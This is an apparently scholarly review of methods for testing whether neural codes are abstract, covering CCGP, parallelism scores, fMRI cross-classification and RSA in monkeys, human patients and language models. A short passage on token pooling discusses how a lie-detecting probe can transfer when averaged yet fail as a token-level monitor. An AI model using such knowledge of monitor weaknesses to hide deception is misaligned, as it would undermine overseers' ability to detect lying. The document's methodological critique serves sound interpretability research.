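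The monkeys' hippocampus had an abstract code for action at this stage, while the patients' had one for image pair. Courellis writes that a high CCGP for image pair necessarily pushes the CCGP for response below chance, because the variables are linked by the same exclusive-or as in the monkey task. This follows only if response has no coordinate of its own, or a short one. If its coordinate has the same length as those for context and image pair, all three variables have a CCGP of 1 without noise. So the task design did not force the low CCGP for response, which is a finding about the patients' brains.

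Courellis offers two possible reasons for the differences between species. The people saw recognizable images, to which neurons in the human hippocampus respond strongly, while the monkeys saw fractals. The monkeys also represented context abstractly in frontal areas, possibly because long training spread the code from the hippocampus to the cortex.

### A stronger signal or a different format

In sessions without inference, even an ordinary decoder could not reliably decode context from hippocampal activity across all conditions (p = 0.12). It is therefore unsurprising that CCGP was at chance, since there was little signal to transfer. The main comparison does not show whether inference came with a new format or just a stronger signal.

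An analysis of pairs of images comes closer to separating these. The researchers trained a decoder to tell the contexts apart on trials with one image, then tested it on trials with the same image or a different one. When the image was the same, accuracy was 0.63 without inference and 0.67 with it (p = 0.065). When the images differed, accuracy was at chance without inference and significantly higher with it (p = 0.012). The PS was also significantly higher with inference (p = 0.015). Apparently a change of context moved the activity for each image in its own direction, and those directions were better aligned in sessions with inference.

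These p-values are based on less independent data than six separate pairs would provide. The six pairs come from only four images, and each pair's ordinary decoding score is the average of two single-image scores. A rise from 0.63 to 0.67 that narrowly misses significance is also poor evidence that the amount of information stayed the same.

Changes in single neurons were consistent with better alignment. For each neuron, the researchers checked whether a change of context pushed its firing rate the same way for all four images, on a scale from 0 (up for two images, down for two) to 4 (the same for all). The average rose from 1.8 to 2.9. But the signal also grew, as the distance between the two contexts in activity space increased from 4.3 to 5.0. Over the same period, the average distance over all 35 dichotomies shrank from 5.8 to 4.2 because hippocampal neurons fired less. Because strength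 and alignment improved together, the recordings alone don't establish which of them the patients needed.

As in the monkeys, the error trials don't show whether the context signal was weaker or in a different format. In sessions with inference, the PS for context was well above chance on correct trials but not significantly above chance on error trials (p = 0.083). In the second before an image appeared, a decoder could read context on trials that were then answered correctly (p = 0.012) but not on those answered incorrectly (p = 0.47).

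The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The representation of context stayed abstract after they excluded every neuron with a significant average response to context, after they excluded neurons from the regions where seizures began, and after they matched the two groups of sessions for accuracy on ordinary trials.

### What instructions changed

After the first session, the experimenter gave every patient the same hint: correct responses usually change together, so it helps to notice which images belong together. The experimenter did not mention that there were two contexts. After a break of about four minutes, the patients did a second session with new images.

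Five patients showed inference only after the hint. In their hippocampus, the CCGP for context went from chance (p = 0.28) to slightly above it (p = 0.047), with 75 neurons in the first session and 93 in the second. Four other patients showed no inference before or after the hint, and a decoder could not read context from their hippocampus in either session.

Comparing the same patients before and after the hint avoids a problem in the main analysis, where differences between patients are mixed with differences in inference. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hint, because all the patients had also practised for a session and none did a second session without hearing it.

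According to *The shape of our thoughts*, a plain-language account by the research team, perhaps the most exciting result is that people could reach the same representational properties through learning or through instruction. The evidence for learning without instruction is thin on its own. Only three patients in this analysis showed inference from the start. Their PS for context was above chance in both sessions, but their CCGP was not above chance in either (p = 0.21 and 0.31). Courellis attributes the mismatch to the small number of neurons, which is plausible because noise affects CCGP more than PS.

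### The task as text

Zeng and Wang converted the task into text for language models. A session is a list with one line per trial, and each line contains a nonsense word such as "baf" or "teq", a response (left or right) and a reward ($25 or $5). The words are meaningless so that a model can't rely on anything it learned about them in training. To get a model's answer, they added the next nonsense word to the list and compared the scores the model gave to "left" and "right" as the following word. They ran 30 sessions of up to 320 trials on each of eleven Llama and Qwen2.5 models. The Llama models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 72 billion.

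The model and the patients receive different feedback. Whatever the model answers, the line added to the text contains the correct response and its reward. After a switch, this line contradicts earlier ones, but no message tells the model that it was wrong. The available information is similar, because a person choosing between two responses can work out the correct one from an error, but the model never has to relate the outcome to its own choice.

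Zeng and Wang classed sessions by the same rule as the researchers who studied patients. The models showed inference in 16.2% of the sessions in which they had learned the associations, and larger models did so more often (a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of model size). In sessions with inference, accuracy fell to nearly zero at a switch and recovered to about 80% on the next new word. In an online version with people, it recovered to more than 90%. People also showed inference in a larger share of sessions, but this comparison flatters them, because Zeng and Wang kept only the 41 participants out of 58 whose overall accuracy reached 80%. The models only had to beat chance. (The open models date from 2024, so these rates are no guide to current ones.)

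To measure the geometry, Zeng and Wang read activations at two moments in each trial. The *baseline stage* is the last position before the nonsense word, and the *stimulus stage* comes after the word, just before the response. They left out the embedding layer, which holds the input before any processing, and the final layer, which is close to the output. For the main analysis, they joined the activations from all the layers in between into one long list of numbers. They kept only correct trials and sorted them into eight conditions by context, response and reward. For CCGP and PS, they used the 16 splits and 24 pairings described in the background section.

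They also trained a context decoder on some nonsense words and tested it on others, which is closer to what the task requires. The table gives both sets of results for context at the stimulus stage.

| Analysis | Measure | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions | Ordinary decoding | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| | CCGP | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| | PS | 0.468 | 0.549 |
| Across nonsense words | Ordinary decoding | 0.788 | 0.862 |
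| | CCGP | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| | PS | 0.407 | 0.495 |

With eight conditions, CCGP was 0.090 higher in sessions with inference (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.130) and PS was 0.081 higher (0.048 to 0.114). The effect was clearest in the top third of the layers, where CCGP was 0.155 higher and PS 0.064 higher. Decoders for the identity of the nonsense word were over 99% accurate in both kinds of session and transferred between contexts equally well. This is expected, because Zeng and Wang read the model's activations just after it processed the word.

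### How to read the context scores

In the eight-condition analysis, ordinary decoding improved by 0.133, more than CCGP did, and the gap between the two widened from 0.152 to 0.195. These figures don't support Zeng and Wang's interpretation that the strengthening of abstract geometry was selective. The analysis across nonsense words is better evidence for a change of format, because there the gap narrowed from 0.034 to 0.012.

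The two versions of CCGP differ so much because of what they leave out. Suppose that a layer represents the nonsense word and nothing about the context. Leave out word A in context 1 and word B in context 2. The training data now contain A only in context 2 and B only in context 1, so the decoder learns to treat A as a sign of context 2 and B as a sign of context 1. It gets both test conditions wrong. This happens in 12 of the 16 splits. In the other four, both left-out conditions have the same word, so the decoder gives them the same answer and is right about one. The CCGP is

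(12 × 0 + 4 × 0.5) / 16 = 0.125,

even though the layer contains no information about context. With a strong code for the word, 0.5 is therefore the wrong benchmark. In the lower layers of the original models, Zeng and Wang did find a context CCGP of only 0.29. A layer needs a substantial context signal just to reach 0.5 on this test. Training on some words and testing on others avoids the problem, because a layer without context information would then score 0.5.

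One of their control analyses supports the same conclusion. When they removed the directions that code the word, the response and the reward, the CCGP for context partly recovered. Removing the same number of random directions did not have this effect.

The transfer scores between nonsense words are thus easier to interpret, but they complicate the link between abstract format and inference. The scores already averaged 0.754 in sessions without inference. Context was therefore in an abstract format by Bernardi and colleagues' definition in those sessions too, so an abstract format was not enough for the model to infer the new rules. In the patients' hippocampus, by contrast, transfer between images was at chance without inference. The model may have had a well-arranged context code that updated too slowly after a switch. The geometric measures might not detect this delay because they pool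 correct trials from whole blocks, most of them well after a switch, whereas inference depends on the first few trials.

The baseline scores are even higher, with a context CCGP of 0.884 without inference and 0.911 with it, but they are weak evidence of abstraction. Decoders could not tell the nonsense words apart at this stage, which implies that Zeng and Wang labelled the conditions by the coming trial. The model's baseline activity can't reflect which word is coming, so the four conditions of each context are random samples of the same activity, and leaving one out makes the test no harder than ordinary decoding. Ordinary decoding scores were almost identical, at 0.895 and 0.921. The studies of monkeys and patients avoided this problem by using the previous trial to define baseline conditions.

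Model size could also explain part of the difference between sessions with and without inference. Larger models produced more sessions with inference, and their context was easier to decode. Zeng and Wang's significance test doesn't rule this out, because it shuffles the labels "with inference" and "without inference" among all sessions, not within each model. Their analysis of errors is less exposed to this problem because it compares trials within sessions with inference. In those sessions, context geometry was weaker on error trials, especially in PS.

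### Training the geometry directly

Intervening on the same models also avoids confounding by size. Zeng and Wang tried two interventions, both with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

In one, they trained the models to predict responses and rewards in new sessions with different nonsense words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on the first new word after a switch rose from 0.45 to 0.77. Over all layers, the CCGP for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and the PS from 0.481 to 0.638. The geometry therefore became more abstract as the models learned the task. This does not show that the geometry helps, because the training rewarded correct answers directly, and a better estimate of the current context would improve the answers as well as the CCGP and PS.

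The other intervention trained the geometry and left the answers alone. Each of the three variables has four coding directions, one for each setting of the other two variables. Apart from scaling, the training loss is

L = Σ (1 − cos θᵢⱼ), where θᵢⱼ is the angle between coding directions i and j of the same variable. The sum covers all pairs i < j for context, response and reward.

L is zero when all four directions of each variable are parallel. If the three variables also have different directions, the eight centres form a box, possibly skewed, whose faces are all parallelograms. This makes the representation factorized. The loss has no term for the model's output.

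After this training, 43.2% of sessions showed inference, and accuracy on the first new word was 0.63. This change in behaviour is the evidence, because the loss L did not directly reward it. L is essentially PS with a fixed pairing and a reversed sign, so the rise in PS was predictable and is not evidence. A rise in CCGP is nearly as predictable.

The effect of the loss also depended on which layers Zeng and Wang applied it to. On the higher layers alone, it raised accuracy on the first new word by 0.206, and on the middle layers by 0.166. On the lower layers the gain was 0.048, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So an arbitrary small change to the weights is not enough to improve accuracy. The comparison is less helpful for identifying what the useful change was, because the lower layers contain little context information to rearrange.

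The main difficulty is that computing the loss requires sorting trials by their true context, correct response and reward, which gives the model a training signal about the hidden variable. Because each centre is a noisy average over a limited batch of trials, the differences between centres are rarely parallel. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model's context signal stronger and more accurate, as well as by turning its coding directions. The loss also favours a clear, consistent signal for the correct response at the position where the model chooses between "left" and "right".

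Accuracy also rose, from 0.71 to 0.82, at the end of the recovery period after a switch, when the text already contained several examples of the new rules. Better tracking of the context in general would produce both this gain and the gain on the first new word.

Zeng and Wang compare the trained models with the original ones and with models trained at other depths. A more informative control would train a model to make context easier to decode without making its coding directions more parallel. If inference improved just as much, parallelism would not be the cause. Another control would apply the loss to dichotomies that have no role in the task, to see how much of the benefit comes from this kind of training in general. The experiment is still better evidence of causation than any of the recordings from monkeys or patients. It supports the claim that improving a model's internal code for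 context improves inference, but it doesn't establish whether parallel directions are responsible.

### Two variables in ordinary pretrained models

A model might represent variables separately even when no task requires it. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this on ten models with up to about 7 billion parameters, without further training. They wrote documents of 48 very short sentences that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics, house and field, every four. Two hidden variables, which they call *timers*, are the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic switch. They analyse the values 0, 1 and 2 of each timer and read the middle-layer activation at the end of each sentence.

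The average activations for a timer's three values are three points, which define a plane. To see whether the timers depend on different directions, Zhang and Marin-Llobet removed one timer's plane from the activations, trained a new decoder on what was left, and tested it on other documents. They also measured how similar one timer's coding directions were at different values of the other timer.

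| | Language timer | Topic timer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy (chance is 0.33) | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| After removing its own plane | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| After removing the other timer's plane | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Cosine between coding directions at different values of the other timer | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Cosine between two estimates of the same direction | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Removing the language plane eliminated 84% of the above-chance accuracy for the language timer, while removing the topic plane eliminated 1.6%. The planes are not perpendicular, however, since the smallest angle between them averaged 53.9 degrees, compared with 79.7 for unrelated planes in the same space. Each plane also contained some information about the other timer. These results are compatible with a factorized representation, which does not require the directions of different variables to be perpendicular.

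The last row of the table shows roughly how high the cosine could go, based on comparing two estimates of the same direction. This ceiling is needed because noisy estimates give a cosine below 1 even when the underlying directions are perfectly parallel. For the language timer, the cosine of 0.86 is close to the ceiling of 0.89. For the topic timer, the cosine of 0.33 is well below the ceiling of 0.59, so its coding direction seems to depend on the language timer. Zeng and Wang report a parallelism score of about 0.5 without such a ceiling, so it is hard to tell how far from parallel the underlying directions were.

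Zhang and Marin-Llobet also fitted the nine centres, one for each combination of timer values, as a common point plus a separate contribution from each timer. The remaining interaction between the timers accounted for an average of 10.1% of the variance among the centres. Noise alone would leave about 5.2%, and shuffled labels leave about 50%. This model also predicted the centres in new documents slightly better than one that fitted each combination's position independently (81.0% of the variance against 78.2%). These averages probably describe the language timer better than the topic timer, whose signal is much weaker.

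The separation held for timers with up to 51 values and for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It was less clean in human-written dialogue, with timers for types of utterance and for expressions of emotion. Removing the wrong plane did 12.6% as much damage as removing the right one in the dialogue, compared with 3.5% in a matched analysis of the artificial documents.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet then tried *steering*, adding a direction to a model's activations to see whether its output changes. Moving an activation from the centre for one timer value to the centre for another gave the intended decoder reading in 94.2% of cases, against 6.6% for a random movement of the same size. To test the output, they moved the language timer from 1 to 2 and compared the probabilities of an English and a German next sentence. On average, this had no larger effect than an equal movement along the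 topic timer, and its effect was larger in only five of the ten models.

The models did use the language schedule. With the time since the last switch held equal, all ten models' predictions still depended strongly on whether the language changed every three sentences or every four. A decoder can therefore respond reliably to a direction even when moving the activation along it has no consistent effect on what the model writes. However, the steering test tried only one change of value, at one position in one layer. A language model can also look back at every earlier sentence, so it may work out the timer again from the text, in which case altering a single activation would make little difference.

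## A false positive in the visual cortex

CCGP is related to an older brain-imaging method, *cross-classification*, which trains a decoder on brain scans from one context and tests it on scans from another. Under the splitting rule that Alleman and colleagues use, CCGP is the average cross-classification accuracy over all choices of training context. The main difference is in the data, and it matters a great deal. The studies of monkeys and patients recorded single neurons, whereas a scanner measures the combined activity of all the neurons in a small block of tissue.

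### What researchers took the test to prove

Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, reviewed the imaging studies and presented the test as a way to find abstract representations. In their standard example, a decoder trained on scans of a person looking at an apple or a banana can also identify which one the person is touching. They conclude that the brain area represents the object in the same way for both senses. In their own earlier experiment, several brain areas responded to both sights and sounds, but a decoder trained on the sounds of six objects could identify the same objects in silent videos, and vice versa, in only one of those areas.

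As with CCGP, the test can fail when ordinary decoding succeeds. Kaplan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made or watched the gestures of rock, paper, scissors. Using scans of a parietal area, one decoder could identify which gesture a person was making and another could identify which gesture the person was watching, but neither worked on scans from the other condition. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that such an area may contain two intermingled populations of neurons, one for making gestures and one for watching them.

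They also warn that if one object attracts more attention than the other, whether the person sees it or hears it, a decoder may transfer by detecting attention instead of the object. They advise comparing accuracy in the new context with accuracy in the training context, which is a "soft ceiling" on what to expect. They recommend reporting transfer in both directions, because a decoder sometimes transfers in only one, for example from imagined actions to performed ones but not back.

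### Orientation and position

To test whether cross-classification gives the right answer, researchers need a brain area where they already know it. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, chose the primary visual cortex, or V1. A typical neuron there responds to edges at a certain angle in one small part of the visual field. So when a striped pattern appears in one place, which neurons respond depends on the angle of the stripes.

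Five volunteers each spent about eight hours in a scanner and saw 3,240 striped patterns. The stripes had one of four orientations and appeared in one of four positions around the centre of the screen, making 16 conditions. To keep their eyes still and their attention off the stripes, the volunteers continuously reported which side of a small central ring had a gap. The scanner divided the brain into *voxels*, here cubes 2.4 millimetres across.

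Soto and Narasiwodeyar trained linear decoders for position (top right or bottom left) on patterns with a single orientation, then tested them on all four orientations. They also trained decoders for orientation at a single position and tested them at all four positions.

| | Decoding position | Decoding orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance accuracy | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| In the training context | near 1 | above chance in 8 of 10 analyses |
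| In new contexts | near 1, above chance in every test (p < 0.001) | much lower, but above chance somewhere in 2 of those 8 |

Someone who knew nothing about V1 would conclude from the left column that its code for position does not depend on orientation. The right column contains two more false positives. With a 5% error rate, two or more false positives in eight would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence of a problem comes mainly from the position results.

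A minority of V1 neurons respond to stripes at any angle, so a decoder applied directly to V1 neurons might also transfer position better than chance. Position would then be in an abstract format under the definition of Bernardi and colleagues. The result is clearly a false positive only if it is taken as evidence that the code is *invariant*, meaning that the neural activity for a position stays the same when the orientation changes. Soto and Narasiwodeyar anticipate this objection, which is one reason they also ran simulations in which the two contexts share no neurons.

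### How adding up neurons hides a change of code

A small example shows how a decoder can transfer between codes that have nothing in common. Suppose a variable has two values, A and B, and each neuron fires one spike when a particular value appears in a particular context and otherwise stays silent. Two voxels contain the following numbers of neurons.

| Neurons that respond to | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 |
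|---|---|---|
| A in context 1 | 60 | 40 |
| B in context 1 | 40 | 60 |
| A in context 2 | 60 | 40 |
| B in context 2 | 40 | 60 |

Only one of the four groups fires at a time, so each row also gives the total activity of the voxels in that condition. A decoder trained in context 1 can subtract voxel 2's activity from voxel 1's, which gives +20 for A and −20 for B. The same subtraction gives +20 and −20 in context 2, so the decoder's accuracy there is 1. The PS is also 1.

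When trained on the 400 individual neurons in context 1, the decoder learns positive weights for the neurons that respond to A and negative weights for those that respond to B. The other 200 neurons never fire in training, so their weights are zero. Only those 200 fire in context 2, so every score is 0, which lies on the decoder's boundary, and accuracy is at chance. The PS is also 0, because the two coding directions have no neurons in common.

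V1 resembles this example. Its map of positions is coarse, on about the same scale as the voxels, while orientation preferences vary over much smaller distances. Each voxel therefore contains neurons for every orientation in similar proportions, and its total activity depends strongly on where the stripes are and only slightly on their angle. Kaplan and colleagues gave intermingled populations as a reason for cross-classification to fail, but intermingling can also make it succeed. The result depends on whether the populations are spread across the voxels in the same way.

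Soto and Narasiwodeyar simulated two separate populations with similar preferences, one active in each context. When both populations contributed to each voxel in nearly the same proportions, cross-classification produced a false positive almost every time. They then changed the proportions at random. Even when the typical change was five times the average weight, the false-positive rate was about 30%.

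Soto and Narasiwodeyar's other argument that the problem is widespread is weaker, because it treats a share of dimensions as a probability. In a model with ten types of neuron per context, 20 weights describe how a voxel combines them. The voxel responds identically in both contexts to each of four stimuli only if the weights satisfy four equations. That leaves 16 of the 20 dimensions free, or 80%, so they infer that most possible measurements would produce false invariance. But weights chosen at random would almost never satisfy the equations, just as a point chosen at random in a room would almost never lie on a tabletop, even though the tabletop has two of the room's three dimensions. The calculation does support their advice to use many values of the decoded variable, since each value adds an equation.

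### Testing against invariance as well

Accuracy above chance rules out a code that is completely replaced when the context changes, but it does not establish that the code is invariant. The worked example in the background section lies between these two extremes when k is between 0 and 1.

Voxels make the problem worse in one direction only. If the neurons respond identically in two contexts, their sums must be identical too. If they respond differently, the sums may still be the same. Adding up neurons can therefore make a context-dependent code look invariant, but it can't make an invariant code look context-dependent. (An exception is possible if the context alters how blood flow, which the scanner measures, follows neural activity.)

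Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend adding a second test, whose null hypothesis is invariance, and interpreting the two together.

| | Transfer not above chance | Transfer above chance |
|---|---|---|
| **No significant departure from invariance** | Inconclusive | Code probably closer to invariance |
| **Significant departure from invariance** | Code probably closer to complete dependence on context | Inconclusive |

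The simplest version of the second test checks whether accuracy falls between the training context and a new one. A more sensitive version, the *decoding separability test*, compares the decoder's scores before the threshold turns them into answers. If p₁(s) and p₂(s) are the distributions of scores for the same stimulus in two contexts, the distance between them is

L1 = ∫ |p₁(s) − p₂(s)| ds.

The researchers add up this distance across the values of the decoded variable. They then shuffle the context labels 5,000 times to see how large the total would be if context made no difference.

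Scores can reveal more than accuracy. If the counts for context 2, in the lower half of the voxel table, were 55 and 45 instead of 60 and 40, the scores there would be +10 and −10, halfway from their original values to the boundary. With little noise, every answer would still be correct, so accuracy wouldn't change.

In V1, accuracy for position did not fall significantly in any of the five volunteers, but the decoding separability test found departures from invariance in all of them and in 17 of the 20 analyses. The joint verdict for position is therefore "inconclusive", which is better than a confident but wrong verdict. For orientation, accuracy fell significantly in all eight analyses where the decoder had worked in its training context. The two false positives became inconclusive, and the other six analyses correctly indicated dependence on context.

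The joint test helps prevent overconfident claims, but it often leaves the question open. Exact invariance is so strict a hypothesis that, with enough data, a test will detect departures from it in almost any real representation. For example, the decoding separability test would reject invariance for the skewed parallelogram in the background section, because the scores shift between settings.

Too little data creates the opposite risk, because noise in the scans can make a test miss a departure from invariance. In another simulation with unrelated codes, the researchers chose the voxel weights to make the two contexts look alike. At moderate noise, the accuracy version often missed the difference, and the joint verdict wrongly favoured invariance. The decoding separability test avoided this error in the simulations, although Soto and Narasiwodeyar warn that it is less sensitive on real data.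 Neither version helps with the attention problem that Kaplan and colleagues raised. If attention differs between two objects in exactly the same way in both contexts, a decoder that detects attention will pass both tests.

Measuring how far a code is from invariance would be more useful. Soto and Narasiwodeyar tried this in a simulation, using the overlap between score distributions. Even the better of their two versions accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the simulated neurons' true invariance.

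### Comparing transfer with what noise allows

Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, approach the question of degree differently. They ask how well a decoder would transfer if the two codes had the same direction, given how noisy the data are. Let d₁ and d₂ be the coding directions in two contexts, scaled by the noise. The information in each context and the generalization between them are

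I₁ = d₁·d₁, I₂ = d₂·d₂ and G = d₁·d₂.

Each product combines estimates from separate sets of trials, so noise does not inflate it. If the two directions are the same, G equals √(I₁I₂), even when the signal is stronger in one context. The ratio G/√(I₁I₂) is the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is a PS corrected for noise. Zhang and Marin-Llobet's ceiling for the timers in language models serves the same purpose.

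Suppose that I₁ = 4, I₂ = 1 and G = 1. Identical directions would give G = 2, so the cosine is 0.5 and the directions are 60 degrees apart. Researchers often use the smaller of the two information values as the benchmark, which would make generalization look perfect here. The formula does not work for accuracies, because they level off near 1. When signals are very weak, it also underestimates the expected transfer, which makes the codes look too similar.

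Sandhaeger and Siegel also show why testing more people may not remove false positives. They simulated 100 neurons, with different neurons carrying the variable in each context. Ten sensors recorded overlapping mixtures of the neurons' activity. If the patterns varied independently from person to person, the spurious transfer was positive in some people and negative in others, and the false-positive rate was the expected 5%. If everyone had the same pattern, or if most neurons changed their activity in the same direction, the rate could approach 100%. In a more realistic simulation of magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, two unrelated codes 50 millimetres apart produced significant transfer in about 70% of experiments.

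Spurious transfer was usually much weaker than identical codes would produce. When Sandhaeger and Siegel required transfer to be both above zero and not significantly below the level expected from identical codes, false positives mostly fell to the expected rate or lower. The main exception was weak signals from codes in the same brain area.

They then applied the measure to real recordings from 19 people who saw high- or low-contrast patterns on the left or right of a screen. The code for contrast transferred significantly between the two sides. Soon after the pattern appeared, the transfer was far below the benchmark and could have been spurious. Later it was still significantly below the benchmark but close to it, which is much better evidence of a shared code. A test against chance alone would not have distinguished the two periods.

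### From voxels to tokens

A test against invariance is also useful when researchers record neurons directly. Chen, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments*, decoded the location of mice in a maze from 38 to 104 prefrontal neurons per session. They compared a memory task with free exploration by calculating

½ (accuracy within A + accuracy within B − accuracy from A to B − accuracy from B to A),

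which should be about zero if the codes are identical. They found that the code for location differed between the two contexts. (Free exploration always came after the task, so a slow drift in firing could have contributed.) In the worked example at k = 0.5, with noise, a decoder for context scores 0.87 within the setting it was trained on and 0.75 in the other. The measure is therefore 0.12, even though transfer is well above chance.

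None of these studies examined language models, so applying their findings to language models requires inference. In a language model, a researcher can read the exact value of every unit in a layer, and later layers compute from the same values. The researcher doesn't have to rely on a measurement that sums separate units, as a voxel does, so the mistake made in V1 should mostly disappear. It could return if the researcher first compressed the activations into a few dimensions, since this mixes units much as a voxel does.

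Combining activations across *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, also loses information. A model produces one activation per token at each layer, and researchers often average these or take each unit's largest value. Suppose a layer has two units and a text has two tokens. In context 1, a lie moves the activation by (1, 3) at the first token and by (1, −3) at the second. In context 2, the order is reversed. At either token, the cosine between the two contexts' coding directions is −0.8, and a decoder trained at that token in one context gives reversed answers in the other. After averaging, a lie moves the activation by (1, 0) in both contexts, and the decoder transfers perfectly.

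A detector that always averages over the whole text would work in both of these contexts, so the transfer is real in practice. But it does not show that the model represents lying the same way at each token, and a monitor that checks single tokens as the model writes would fail. Pooling can also make identical codes look different, which adding up neurons in a voxel cannot do. If the texts in one context are longer, a signal at a single token has less effect on the average, while the largest value of each unit tends to rise because there are more tokens. In language models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests changes with the pooling method, so claims of invariance should be tested at individual tokens as well as on pooled activations.

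## Comparing whole patterns of distances

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, compares the whole arrangement of conditions, whereas CCGP and the PS test one variable at a time. RSA also works for two systems with no units in common. If a monkey's visual cortex and a layer of a neural network respond to the same images, a researcher can check whether images that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other, even though a decoder trained on the cortex can't run on the layer.

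### From activity to a matrix

The researcher averages the activity in each condition and computes the distance between every pair of averages. These distances go into a square table, the *dissimilarity matrix*, with one row and one column per condition. The RSA score is the correlation between this matrix and a second one, which can come from another system or from a hypothesis about which conditions should lie close together. The correlation counts each pair of conditions once and leaves out the zeros on the diagonal.

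Suppose the conditions are true and false statements about geography and medicine. If they lie at the corners of the square from the background section, with truth along one axis and topic along the other, the squared distances are:

| | True, geography | False, geography | True, medicine | False, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True, geography** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **False, geography** | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
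| **True, medicine** | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| **False, medicine** | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

This is the matrix of an abstract variable, because falsehood has the same coding direction for both topics. If the code for falsehood is bound to the topic, each condition may instead have a place of its own, equally far from the other three:

| | True, geography | False, geography | True, medicine | False, medicine |
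|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True, geography** | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **False, geography** | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **True, medicine** | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **False, medicine** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

These cases correspond to k = 0 in the earlier example, where a decoder transfers perfectly if there is no noise, and k = 1, where it performs at chance.

### The parallelism score from distances

The distances between the averages already determine the PS. Call the four averages a (true, geography), b (false, geography), c (true, medicine) and d (false, medicine). The coding directions of falsehood are b − a and d − c, and multiplying out the squares shows that

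(b − a)·(d − c) = ½(|a − d|² + |b − c|² − |a − c|² − |b − d|²).

Dividing the dot product by the lengths |b − a| and |d − c|, which are also in the matrix, gives the cosine. At k = 0.5, the squared distance is 5 between conditions that differ in one variable and 8 between conditions that differ in both. The dot product is therefore ½(8 + 8 − 5 − 5) = 3, each length is √5, and the PS is 3/5 = 0.6, as before.

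(The formula needs squared straight-line distances. Many studies use one minus the correlation between two patterns instead. The formula then gives the PS of the patterns after rescaling each one to the same mean and length.)

The RSA score, however, discards much of this information. The table compares the example at several values of k with the perfect square.

| k | Squared distance, one variable differs | Squared distance, both differ | PS | RSA score against the square |
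|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 7.24 | 8 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | −0.6 | −1 |

A correlation depends on which distances are larger and on the relative sizes of the differences between them, but not on how large those differences are compared with the distances. At k = 0.9 the RSA score is still perfect, but with the noise assumed in the background section, a decoder trained on one topic would be only 56% accurate on the other. Real matrices contain more than two distinct distances, so their scores change less abruptly, but adding a constant to every distance never changes a correlation.

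The choice of hypothesis also affects the score. A simple hypothesis matrix for truth has 0 for pairs with the same truth value and 1 for the other pairs. Its correlation with the perfect square is only 0.5, even though the square represents falsehood as abstractly as possible. The correlation would be 1 if all the true statements formed one tight cluster and all the false ones another. This kind of hypothesis therefore tests for clustering, so a modest score is not evidence against an abstract format.

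It is more informative to fit the squared distances with three hypothesis matrices together, one each for truth, topic and their exclusive-or. In the example, the fitted weights are 4, 4 and 4k². The PS of falsehood is then the truth weight minus the exclusive-or weight, divided by their sum. (This shortcut requires the three effects to be at right angles, as they are here.)

### What the averages leave out

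A matrix of averages contains no information about how widely trials scatter around each average, and this scatter limits a decoder. On the square, a decoder for falsehood is 84% accurate if the scatter in each direction has a standard deviation of 1, but only 60% accurate if it is 4. The matrix is the same in both cases. Researchers can rescale the activity before measuring distances, so that separation along a noisy direction counts for less. (A plain cosine between the weights of two decoders has a similar weakness, which weighting by the covariance of the data can reduce.)

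Noise also inflates the distances, because averages over a limited number of trials differ from the true centres. With N dimensions and n trials per condition, noise with standard deviation σ adds an average of 2Nσ²/n to each squared distance. This is 40 for 1,000 dimensions, 50 trials and σ = 1. For the square, the squared distances of 4 and 8 become about 44 and 48. In the formula for the PS, the added 40s cancel in the product, which stays at 4. The squared lengths rise to 44, so the PS is about 0.09 instead of 1.

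A real displacement of each corner in its own direction could produce the same matrix. A researcher can tell the two explanations apart by estimating each distance from two separate sets of trials, as in Sandhaeger and Siegel's correction.

The distances in a matrix are also not independent, because each condition contributes to several of them. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* introduces tests that treat both the subjects and the conditions as samples from larger populations. For honesty, the sampling of conditions matters more, because any data set includes only a small selection of the topics a model might lie about.

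### Similar distances from different features

Two systems can have similar matrices while responding to different things. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrated this in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), using image-classifying networks and recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The recordings covered 3,200 images in eight categories, such as faces, cars and fruits, and gave an 8-by-8 matrix of distances between categories.

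The researchers then added a small white patch to every image, in a position that depended on the image's category. In one version, an algorithm chose the eight positions so that the distances between them followed the monkeys' matrix. For example, if faces were far from cars in the monkeys' activity, the patch for faces was far from the patch for cars. In two other versions, the positions were unrelated to the monkeys' matrix or negatively correlated with it. Networks trained on these images learned to use only the patch. The table compares them with networks trained first on ordinary photographs and then on the unmodified images.

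| Training images | Accuracy when the patch is missing | RSA score with monkey cortex when the patch is present |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | Unaffected | Baseline |
| Patch positions follow the monkeys' matrix | About chance | No significant difference from baseline (p = 0.384) |
| Unrelated positions | About chance | Significantly lower |
| Negatively correlated positions | About chance | Lowest |

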